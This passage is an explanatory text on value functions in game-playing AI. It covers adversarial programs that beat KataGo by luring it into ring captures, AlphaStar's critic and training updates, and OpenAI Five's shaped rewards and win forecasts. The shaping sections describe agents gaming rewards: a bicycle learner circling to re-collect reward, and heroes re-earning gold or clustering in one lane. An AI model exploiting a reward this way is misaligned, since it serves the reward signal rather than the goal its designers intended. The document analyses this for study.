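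### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

One game can't show how often such errors occur. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for them systematically in KataGo, a free program by David Wu that plays far better than any human. Like TD-Gammon, KataGo learned from self-play, and its network outputs both a policy and a win probability. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see its weights. The adversary learned only from its own side's moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

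The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes and trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, then captures the ring. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the smaller group first, as even an amateur would. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

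KataGo's estimate of its own chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. By the blown-lead benchmark, a player should reach 99% and then lose in at most about 1% of games. KataGo lost 97% of 1,000 games against this adversary. It used 4,096 *visits* (a measure of how many simulations the search runs) per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The sample is small, but a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 83% leaves little doubt that KataGo would lose more often than not.

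The weakness extends beyond one program and one sequence of moves. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the method to beat several other leading programs.

### Why average accuracy did not reveal the problem

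A network's average error depends on how often each position occurs in the test. If $d(s)$ is the frequency of position $s$ and $e(s)$ the network's error there, then

$$\text{average error}=\sum_s d(s)\,e(s)$$

Suppose that misjudged rings appear in one in 10,000 self-play positions, and the network always gives the losing side a 99% chance in them. The squared error on each is $0.99^2=0.98$, but together they add only 0.0001 to the Brier score. A calibration test on self-play would not reveal them either, because they would be a tiny share of the positions rated at 99%. An opponent who steers every game towards a ring changes $d$ but not the network. Accuracy on self-play positions is therefore good evidence about similar games, but weak evidence about positions that an opponent deliberately seeks out.

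Wu gives a similar account in a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The patterns that usually show whether a group is safe fail when the group forms a loop. Loops are rare in the training games, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges looped ones. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake by default. People can also misjudge some of these shapes at first, but they usually learn the idea quickly once someone explains it.

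Unusual positions can mislead a network even when no opponent is trying to exploit it. Problem 120 in the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, contains a string of more than a dozen stones that one side could capture immediately, but doing so would lose a larger fight. According to a blog post from the trading firm Jane Street, earlier programs failed almost completely on this problem. Wu trained a version of KataGo on games that all started from the problem's position, and within a week it was finding moves that were not in the human analyses he had seen. A milder version of the problem appears in opening analysis for the small 9 by 9 board. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), deeper analysis left the great majority of the drawn main lines unchanged but greatly changed the evaluations of some side variations.

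Researchers who use KataGo to measure games need to check it on the kind of game they are measuring. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) calculates the "tension" in a game from KataGo's predictions of who will own each point. The results stayed stable when the researchers varied the main search from 20 to 200 visits, but all the test games were KataGo self-play. The check shows that the amount of search matters little in positions that KataGo itself reaches, but it can't show whether the predictions are correct in positions that only people or adversaries create. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) use a more independent standard by testing the program on endgame puzzles for which another program can calculate the exact score and the best moves.

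### How far retraining helped

From December 2022, the KataGo project started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions based on the ring attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. The training labels still came from self-play, which suggests that KataGo could work out the correct results once its games started from these positions. Its earlier training had mainly lacked such games.

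This improvement did not carry over to new versions of the attack. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the May 2023 network, after which the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. The table combines results from the two studies.

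| Program attacked | Defence | Games lost at 4,096 visits | Games lost with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions added for 5 months | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring positions added for a year | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring positions added for 1.4 years | 75% | 56% (65,536) |
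| Tseng and colleagues' version of KataGo | Nine rounds against new adversaries | 59% | 42% (65,536) |
| Tseng and colleagues' transformer | Different kind of network | – | 78% (65,536) |

The losses from 2023 to 2024 show that KataGo, after learning to beat known attacks, was still vulnerable to other versions of the same attack. The losses rose over that period, but each network faced a different adversary, so the rise does not mean that retraining made KataGo worse. Training most of the adversaries took only 9% to 26% as much computing power as training the programs they beat.

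In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against, usually losing only a few percent of games, but the final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. To a human, these attacks differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest finding attacks with less computing power, or training with more varied opponents, as AlphaStar's league did by including agents dedicated to exploiting others.

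Wu had proposed that the weakness might come from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and it lost to ring attacks too, so convolution is not necessary for the weakness. Self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore these positions, but the experiment did not test this directly.

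By 2026 KataGo was judging rings much better. Wu said in the March interview that the network now evaluates the vast majority of the previously misjudged positions correctly, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, in how many empty points they touch and in how they interact with other groups, and adding examples can't cover every combination. KataGo has since released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers Are Here*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights but does not mention rings. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume the new design solves the problem. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show how often a new adversary would beat today's version.

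KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received two extra stones and more time for a 2026 match against it because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

### When more search corrects the error

A Go program rarely relies on the value network's first estimate, because search can correct many of the network's mistakes. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries won 81% of games against the nine-round version of KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another adversary exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier board position. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it also became less effective as KataGo searched more. This trap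 is only a few moves deep, so a modest search can reach the point where the mistake becomes obvious.

Search works less well when the network makes the same error in the positions it reaches. If $N$ evaluations have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in their average shrinks to about $\sigma/\sqrt N$. If they also share an error $b$, the average stays wrong by $b$ however large $N$ becomes. In many ring positions, the network's estimate is wrong until just before the capture, so almost every evaluation in the search tree is wrong in the same direction. KataGo also lacks AlphaGo's rollouts, which at least play the game out to a real result.

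The search could still find the capture if it followed the right line far enough. But it chooses lines partly by their evaluations, so few simulations follow the adversary's plan while the network rates it as hopeless. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research by Tseng and colleagues, suggested that the attacks work this way, by delaying the collapse until it is too far ahead for the network to detect. This is speculation, but it fits with KataGo often detecting the danger only one move before the capture.

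The same limit applies to Go players who use KataGo to review their games. An estimate that stays at 99% after ten times as many visits is reassuring in an ordinary position, but it is weak evidence when a large ring of stones is on the board. A better check in that case is to play out the suspected capture move by move and see whether the estimate falls.

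## StarCraft II: the value function that trained AlphaStar

AlphaGo and KataGo use their value networks whenever they choose a move. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used its value function only in training, to turn the result of each game into feedback on the actions that led to it. When AlphaStar played people, it chose its actions without the value function.

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, build an army and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each player controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), and a "fog of war" hides whatever a player's units can't see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. AlphaStar's network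 first learned to imitate human games, then improved by playing against other versions of itself.

### One result for thousands of actions

The October announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that the program has to take thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. The reward at the end is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount, so the ideal value of a state is

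$$V(s)=P(\text{win}\mid s)-P(\text{loss}\mid s)$$

Without draws, this is the same scale that AlphaGo's value network uses, where 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning. If draws are possible, 0.4 could also mean a 60% chance of winning, a 20% chance of drawing and a 20% chance of losing.

A discount would distort this. If each step multiplied later rewards by 0.99, a win 1,000 actions away would be worth only 0.00004. A losing player would also have a reason to drag the game out, because a distant loss would count less than an immediate one.

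Training AlphaStar directly on the final result would reward every action in a won game, including the mistakes. The result also varies far more than any one action can change it. If an action raises the value by 0.02 and the result has a standard deviation of about 1, it takes around 2,500 games for the effect to equal one standard error. AlphaStar therefore used an *actor-critic* method, in which the policy network (the actor) uses the critic's estimates to change its weights $\theta$ in the direction

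$$\left(G_t-V(s_t)\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely, and $G_t$ is an estimate of the total reward from that action onwards. The update makes the policy more likely to repeat the action if $G_t$ is above the critic's value and less likely if it is below. The simplest choice is $G_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})$, which makes the term in brackets the TD error.

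### Learning from slightly old games

TD errors are only as good as the critic. Its training labels came from TD(λ), which blends the next estimate with what happened later:

$$G_t^{\lambda}=r_t+(1-\lambda)V(s_{t+1})+\lambda G_{t+1}^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.8$, a next estimate of 0.2 and a later label of 0.5, the label is $0.2\times0.2+0.8\times0.5=0.44$.

The games also came from a policy that was slightly out of date. Thousands of games ran at once on copies of the network that refreshed every ten seconds, and the learner used each game twice. To correct for this, *V-trace* weights each policy update by how likely the current policy $\pi_\theta$ is to choose the recorded action, compared with the older policy $\pi_{\theta'}$ that played it:

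$$\rho_t=\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta'}(a_t\mid s_t)},\,1\right)$$

If the older policy chose an action 40% of the time and the current one would choose it 10% of the time, the action gets a quarter of its normal weight. Capping the weight at 1 prevents a few actions from dominating the update.

V-trace multiplies these ratios together to pass information from later events back to earlier actions. Ten ratios of 0.8 multiply to 0.11, so events ten actions later hardly count. The problem is worse in StarCraft because sending a unit to two neighbouring points counts as two different actions even when the effect is the same. Vinyals and colleagues reduced the problem for the policy by treating an action's type, timing and other details as independent choices. For the critic, they dropped the correction and used plain TD(λ). The critic's estimates then partly reflect recent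 policies instead of the current one, but results affect its estimates for early states sooner.

### The upgoing update

AlphaStar's policy also learned from a new rule, the *upgoing policy update* (UPGO), which uses the same weighted update with a different estimate of the return:

$$G_t^{U}=\begin{cases}r_t+G_{t+1}^{U}&\text{if }Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\ge V(s_{t+1})\\ r_t+V(s_{t+1})&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

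The action value $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is $r_t+V(s_{t+1})$. UPGO follows the recorded game as long as the next action is at least as good as the policy's average, and substitutes the critic's estimate as soon as an action is worse.

Suppose AlphaStar starts even with its opponent, takes two good actions, makes a mistake and then loses. The last three columns show how much credit each method gives, before weighting.

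| Action | Value before | Value after | Final result only | TD error | UPGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | Lost (−1) | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

Training on the final result penalises all four actions. UPGO credits the first action for the success of the second, which took the value to 0.5, without penalising it for the later mistake. This helps when a good plan needs many correct actions and AlphaStar still gets some of them wrong.

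UPGO's drawback is that it can overvalue risky actions. Suppose one action leads to an all-or-nothing battle with even odds, worth 0 on average, and another leads to a stable position worth 0.2. UPGO scores the first action as +1 when AlphaStar wins the battle but as 0, not −1, when it loses, so the action's average score is 0.5. The second action averages only a little over 0.2, although it is the better choice. This optimism is justified if AlphaStar won through skill, because it can learn to win the battle more often, but if it won by luck, UPGO encourages gambling. The V-trace update runs alongside UPGO and counts losses in full, which limits this bias.

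### Rewards for following human build orders

An accurate value function can still discourage a good strategy. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it uses them badly and usually loses, so the value function correctly gives them a low value under the current policy. The policy then avoids air units, even though they might be an excellent strategy if it practiced using them.

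In many training games, AlphaStar earned extra rewards for following a strategy taken from a human replay. The strategy was described by its build order, meaning the first 20 units and buildings, and by everything present during the game. One reward was based on the *edit distance* between the human's build order and AlphaStar's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. Another was based on the number of mismatches in the overall record of what each had built. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, also used extra rewards, but its designers chose them by hand.

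Each type of extra reward was active only 25% of the time, and each had its own value function. Because the value functions were separate, the win/loss value could still be read as a chance of winning, although for a policy trained partly to copy a human. A single value function for the sum of all the rewards could not have been read this way, because its output would have changed depending on which rewards were active.

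In a simplified test, AlphaStar reached a rating of 149 without human data, while the game's built-in "elite" opponent was rated 603. Starting from an imitation of human play raised AlphaStar's rating to 1,020. Adding a penalty for departing from that imitation raised it to 1,400, and adding the sampled strategies raised it to 1,540. The final version would be expected to beat the previous one about 64% of the time.

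### How much each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues also tested the learning rules by adding them one at a time, and tested the critic with and without the opponent's observations.

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| V-trace alone | 49% |
| With TD(λ) for the critic | 73% |
| With TD(λ) and UPGO | 82% |
| Critic with the opponent's observations | 82% |
| Critic without them | 22% |

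The two versions at 82% are presumably the same full system. If so, hiding the opponent's observations from the critic did more harm than removing both TD(λ) and UPGO, even though the policy never had those observations.

These tests used one map, with Protoss on both sides. AlphaStar trained for at most 10 billion steps against a fixed, equal mix of ten early opponents. In the full run, each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, or roughly 190 billion steps. The 22% could therefore mean that the restricted critic leads to a worse policy, or only to slower learning. The order of the additions also matters, because UPGO's nine-point gain was measured with TD(λ) already in place.

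### Why give the critic hidden information?

A critic can use information that the player won't have, because the player doesn't need the critic during a real game. Researchers call this an *asymmetric* actor-critic method. AlphaStar's critic received the opponent's observations. According to Yekun's (2019) notes on the paper's supplementary files, it also received running scores such as the total value of the units and buildings destroyed.

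Suppose AlphaStar can't see the opponent's base, and in half of such games the opponent is preparing an early attack. AlphaStar wins 30% of the games with an attack and 90% of those without one. Given what it can see, its chance of winning is 60%, which is a value of 0.2 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. A critic whose input shows whether an attack is coming gives −0.4 if it is and 0.8 if it isn't. These still average 0.2, but the variance of the result around the critic's value falls from 0.96 to 0.60. Training therefore no longer penalizes AlphaStar's actions for an attack they did not cause.

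The critic needs the player's own history as well as the hidden information. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, illustrate the problem with a maze in which the colour of a beacon shows which of two exits is the good one. Suppose the good exit gives a reward of 1 and the bad one 0. A player who has seen the beacon can expect 1, while one who has to guess can expect 0.5. A critic that receives only the current state of the maze gives both players the same estimate, which is 0.75 if half of them have seen the beacon. A trip to the beacon and back therefore doesn't change the estimate and receives no credit. The equivalent in StarCraft is scouting, in which a player sends a unit to look at the enemy base.

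Baisero and Amato prove that a value based on the state alone is generally not even well defined when the policy depends on its history. There is no fixed mix of histories behind each state, so the critic's target keeps shifting with the latest training games. Their remedy is to give the critic both the state $s$ and the player's history $h$, because

$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}\left[V(h,s)\mid h\right]$$

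The extra information then averages out and doesn't bias the policy update. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extends the proof to any extra signal that depends on the state, even one that reveals only part of the state. AlphaStar's critic fits this description, since Vinyals and colleagues define it as a function of AlphaStar's full history and the opponent's observations. The hidden information should therefore not have biased AlphaStar's training, although errors in the learned critic, the outdated games and UPGO's optimistic updates still could have.

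The proofs apply less directly when the opponent also has a memory. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove that a critic can use the policy's own compressed memory instead of the full history, provided it also receives the full state. They caution that their set-up doesn't directly cover an opponent that acts on its own memory or is still learning. AlphaStar's opponents acted on their own memory and were sometimes still learning. A frozen opponent's memory could be counted as part of the state, but its current observations don't contain everything it remembers.

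The bias may also be small in practice. Louette and colleagues trained a simulated drone to catch another using only a camera. Over 20 training runs per critic, a critic given only the state did almost as well as their own, even in an arena where a wall could hide the target. Baisero and Amato found clearer benefits from the unbiased critic in tasks designed to require memory.

An unbiased update can still be inefficient. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) shows that a linear critic with access to the state avoids the errors that arise when different situations look the same to the player. But *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that the standard method needs an impractical number of games in some problems. Neither result predicts a gap as large as 22% to 82%.

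### A chance of winning against whom?

AlphaStar's critic estimated results against its training opponents, which came from a league of almost 900 saved players. Three *main agents*, one for each race, tried to beat every opponent. Three *main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the whole league.

Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players. The rest were against old main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters. To choose a past player $B$ for agent $A$, the league used

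$$P(B)=\frac{f\left(P(A\text{ beats }B)\right)}{\sum_C f\left(P(A\text{ beats }C)\right)},\qquad f(x)=(1-x)^p$$

where a larger $p$ puts more weight on hard opponents. Suppose AlphaStar beats one player 90% of the time and another 50%. If it meets them equally often, its average win rate is 70%, and the value at the start of a game is 0.4. With $p=2$, the harder player gets 96% of the games, the win rate falls to about 52%, and the starting value is 0.03. AlphaStar is equally good in both cases.

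This effect is strongest early in the game. As the opponent builds its army, the critic can identify what kind of player the opponent is, and the estimate moves towards AlphaStar's record against that kind. This happens sooner because the critic also receives the opponent's observations.

Vinyals and colleagues counted around three million cycles in AlphaStar's league in which one player usually beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first, so a single number could not have summarised AlphaStar's strength against the whole league. Nearly all of these cycles included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 involved main agents alone.

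The league contained no humans, so its value estimates for games against people depend on those people playing enough like the league's agents. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) note that strong players easily beat AlphaStar with unusual strategies, and they blame poor scouting. One such strategy is the cannon rush, in which a player builds gun turrets beside the enemy base at the start of the game. When the researchers rebuilt AlphaStar's training method, the exploiters also gradually stopped finding weaknesses, which would leave later opponents less varied. Vinyals and colleagues had included a cannon rush among 17 separate test strategies, and the main agents improved against the set as a whole during training, but beating a program's version of a strategy evidently didn't guarantee beating a person's.

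### The forecast on screen and the ladder ratings

DeepMind publicly showed an outcome prediction before the full league existed. Its January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), includes an animation of a game against the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz that shows the network's inputs and activity, some of the actions it was considering and the "predicted outcome". AlphaStar won all ten games in its December 2018 matches against MaNa and another professional, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, including this one.

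The exact meaning of the prediction is unclear. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, lists a reward predictor among the network's outputs, and some agents in this early league had extra goals, such as building more of a particular unit. A prediction that included those goals would not be purely a probability of winning. DeepMind also did not specify whether the prediction used MaNa's view of the game, which appears in the animation but was hidden from the agent playing him. According to Irpan, a different agent played each game of the match, so the same number could have meant different things in different games.

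The later, full version of AlphaStar got its rating by playing people anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server. It played these games without the critic and needed only 55 million of its 139 million weights.

| Race | Games won | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 |

These ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players. In the game's rating model, a player rated $r$ beats one rated $r_i$ with probability about $\Phi\left((r-r_i)/568\right)$, so the Protoss agent's 440-point lead over the Zerg agent corresponds to a 78% chance of beating it. Based on thirty games, each rating has a margin of error of roughly 250 to 300 points. Even at the bottom of its margin, the Zerg agent would rank above about 99.5% of players. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings do not measure how AlphaStar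 would fare against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

Neither the ratings nor the win rates in the ablation tests show whether the critic was calibrated. Researchers could check by running it on the Battle.net replays, which contain what both players saw, and comparing its values with the results. But 90 games would reveal only large errors. If 30 of them reached a state with a value of 0.4, the share won would have a standard error of about eight percentage points around the 70% implied by that value.

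## Dota 2: the rewards, value function and win forecasts of OpenAI Five

AlphaStar had a separate value function for each kind of reward, so its win/loss value still corresponded to a chance of winning. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game Dota 2, had a single value function for the sum of all its rewards, most of which were for things other than winning. To get an estimate of its chance of winning, OpenAI added a separate output to the network that predicted the winner. The forecasts shown to audiences came from this output, not the value function.

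In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Three lanes connect the bases. Each team has three tiers of defensive towers along every lane, with barracks behind the third. OpenAI Five used five copies of one network to control its five heroes, each making around 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes. The network learned through self-play, facing its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in 20%.

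### What the value function predicted

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI Five on rewards that team members designed at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game. Every reward except the one for winning shrinks by 40% for each ten minutes of play. Heroes become far more powerful as a game goes on, so otherwise most of the reward would come late and training would give too little weight to the opening.

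| Event | Reward at the start | At minute 10 | At minute 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Death of the player's own hero | −1 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The training system subtracts the opposing heroes' average reward from each hero's own, so a win is worth +5 and a loss −5. It then mixes the hero's reward $\rho_i$ with the team's average $\bar\rho$:

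$$r_i=(1-\tau)\rho_i+\tau\bar\rho$$

Berner and colleagues call $\tau$ "team spirit". They started it at 0.3, because a hero gets clearer feedback on its own basic skills when it does not share its teammates' rewards, and raised it to 1 during training.

The value function predicts the discounted total of these rewards, and actor-critic training used it in the same way as AlphaStar's value function. Berner and colleagues describe the discount by its horizon, the time over which a future reward loses 63% of its weight. They raised the horizon from one minute to 14. At the one-minute horizon, a certain win 20 minutes away adds practically nothing to the value. At 14 minutes it adds $5e^{-20/14}=1.2$, which is still less than the 2.7 added by a third-tier tower about to fall at minute 10.

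The value can also fall as the chance of winning rises. Suppose an enemy barracks is certain to fall at minute 20, which gives a reward of 2.2. The value includes that 2.2 until the barracks falls, then drops by the same amount because the reward is no longer in the future, although the team is no less likely to win. While $\tau$ was below 1, the five heroes on a team could also have different values, although they all had the same chance of winning.

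Berner and colleagues found by accident that a change to the network could raise the win rate without raising the reward. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered version won about 55% of its games against the original. Its total reward was about the same, which they think is why training had never produced the improvement.

### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

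Reward shaping can change which policy is best. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) at first rewarded a program for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward again on each lap. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a soccer player with a bonus for touching the ball learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

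Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a *potential*, and adds the following reward whenever the player moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a game of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

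$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel, as the intermediate win probabilities do in WPA. If $\Phi$ is zero once the game is over, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the player's choices cannot affect. The added rewards therefore lower the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, although it may be harmless in others.

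Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the theorem with a simplified bicycle. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discount. If each step forward also gives a bonus of 3, one step forward and one back total $(-1+3)-1=+1$, so riding back and forth forever gives more reward than reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, each step back also subtracts 3. The same two steps then total $(-1+3)+(-1-3)=-2$, the same as without shaping.

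The theorem covers a single agent, as Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note, whereas Dota 2 has two teams that both learn. But the shaping rewards cancel out no matter what the opponents do, so they don't change the best reply to any given opponent. Shaping can still change which opponents the program meets in self-play, because it affects what both sides learn.

### Why the guarantee did not cover OpenAI Five

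Berner and colleagues write that they modelled their rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but that its guarantees "do not apply here". They don't explain why, but the rewards violate the conditions for those guarantees in several ways.

One fault in OpenAI Five's reward is the same as in the bicycle example. A hero receives a reward of 0.006 for each unit of gold it earns and keeps the reward if it later loses the gold. Early in the game, a hero that earns 300 gold, loses it and earns it again receives a reward of 1.8 twice. A shaping reward that used gold as its potential would have subtracted 1.8 when the hero lost the gold.

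Buildings can't produce such a loop, because a destroyed tower stays destroyed. But a potential must also return to zero when the game ends, so the program would have to give back its bonuses for towers and barracks. OpenAI Five kept them, even in defeat. Destroying a barracks at minute 20 earns a reward of 2.2. At the longest horizon, the difference between certain victory and certain defeat half an hour later is discounted to only $10e^{-30/14}=1.2$. If a team had to choose between the barracks and the win, the barracks would therefore earn more reward. Destroying barracks usually helps a team win, so this conflict may seldom have mattered.

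The ten-minute adjustment also keeps losses and gains in health from cancelling exactly, because the reward for regaining health is slightly smaller than the earlier penalty for losing it.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics also uses rewards without the guarantee. In OpenAI Five, such rewards at one stage led all five heroes to stay together in one lane, which earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two. Berner and colleagues added a penalty for leaving an assigned lane, though a later test showed little benefit from it.

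OpenAI also trained a small version on wins and losses alone, with a one-hour horizon. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a program that followed hand-written rules. On this scale, a lead of 8.3 points means an 80% chance of winning. The program could learn to play without the added rewards, but it learned far more slowly. Nobody ran the win-only version at full scale, so it isn't known whether it would have overtaken the version that beat the world champions, which was rated 254.

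### Using a learned value function as the potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a learned estimate of the value function. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true value under best play, because every state's remaining value then becomes zero. The average reward for an action is then its value minus the best action's value, so a learner that looks only one step ahead can choose correctly.

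If there is no discount, the reward for winning is 1, and the potential $\Phi$ is the win probability during play and zero afterwards, then the shaped reward for each play is its win probability added (WPA). Rewarding a player with its WPA is therefore potential-based shaping and does not change which policy wins most often.

This holds even if the win probabilities are wrong. Suppose a value network gives a losing position a 99% chance of winning, as KataGo did with its rings. The player gains a large bonus for reaching the position and loses it when the estimate falls. The bonus can still mislead training for a long time, especially if the estimate falls much later, but it can't make the losing position a good choice in the end.

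Rewarding the player with the value itself at every step would not give this protection, because the player could stay in an overrated state and collect the reward repeatedly. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019), a paper on learning a value function from video, offers the difference form as an alternative because a program that maximises the value directly can get stuck in states where the value function is wrong.

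A state's potential also has to stay the same from when a player enters the state until it leaves. If the network gives the state 0.6 when the player enters and an update raises that to 0.7 before the player leaves, the player loses 0.1 whatever it does. Freezing the network during each game would prevent this.

Actor-critic training may gain little from potential-based shaping, because it already uses the same subtraction. If the critic's estimate $V$ serves as the potential, the shaped reward is $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, which is the TD error the policy learns from. *Reinforcement Learning* mentions a related proof that, when a program stores a separate value for each state, shaping with $\Phi$ has the same effect as initializing the value estimates to $\Phi$. A learned potential is most useful when it contains knowledge the new learner lacks, for example from recordings of other players.

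### An output that predicts only the winner

A few small layers attached to OpenAI Five's main network produced the win forecast. The forecast was not used to choose actions. Like the program's policy, it was based only on what the program's own team could see.

Training it was awkward because the system learned from pieces of games about 30 seconds long, and only the last piece of each game contains the result. Berner and colleagues used bootstrapped targets for the others. For a segment that ends at time $t_2$, the label for every step is

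$$y=\begin{cases}1&\text{last segment, and the team wins}\\0&\text{last segment, and the team loses}\\\hat y(t_2)&\text{any other segment}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat y(t_2)$ is the network's own forecast at the end of the segment. If that forecast is 0.7, all the steps in the segment get the label 0.7. A 45-minute game has about 80 segments, and the result moves back only one segment at a time, as in Sutton's experiments with λ = 0. The forecast for the opening therefore depends on a long chain of later forecasts, and errors can pass back along it. OpenAI could afford so slow a method because it had an enormous supply of games. By April 2019, the program had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, according to OpenAI (2019).

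These labels are not discounted, so the output estimates the win probability. Other outputs predicted whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building, using a discount with a two-minute horizon. An event certain to happen in two minutes would get a prediction of only 37%, and Berner and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as probabilities. They describe the win forecasts as having "a degree of calibration and accuracy", but give no calibration figures, even for self-play.

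### Choosing heroes from 4,900,896 line-ups

Before a game of Dota 2, the teams take turns choosing heroes. OpenAI Five trained with random line-ups and never learned to choose. But the heroes are the main thing that differs between games at the first moment, so the opening win forecast is effectively a rating of the two line-ups. With a pool of 17 heroes, the number of possible match-ups is

$$\binom{17}{5}\binom{12}{5}=6188\times792=4{,}900{,}896$$

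OpenAI computed the forecast for every possible pairing of line-ups in advance. Irpan gives twice as many pairings because he also counts which side of the map each line-up plays on.

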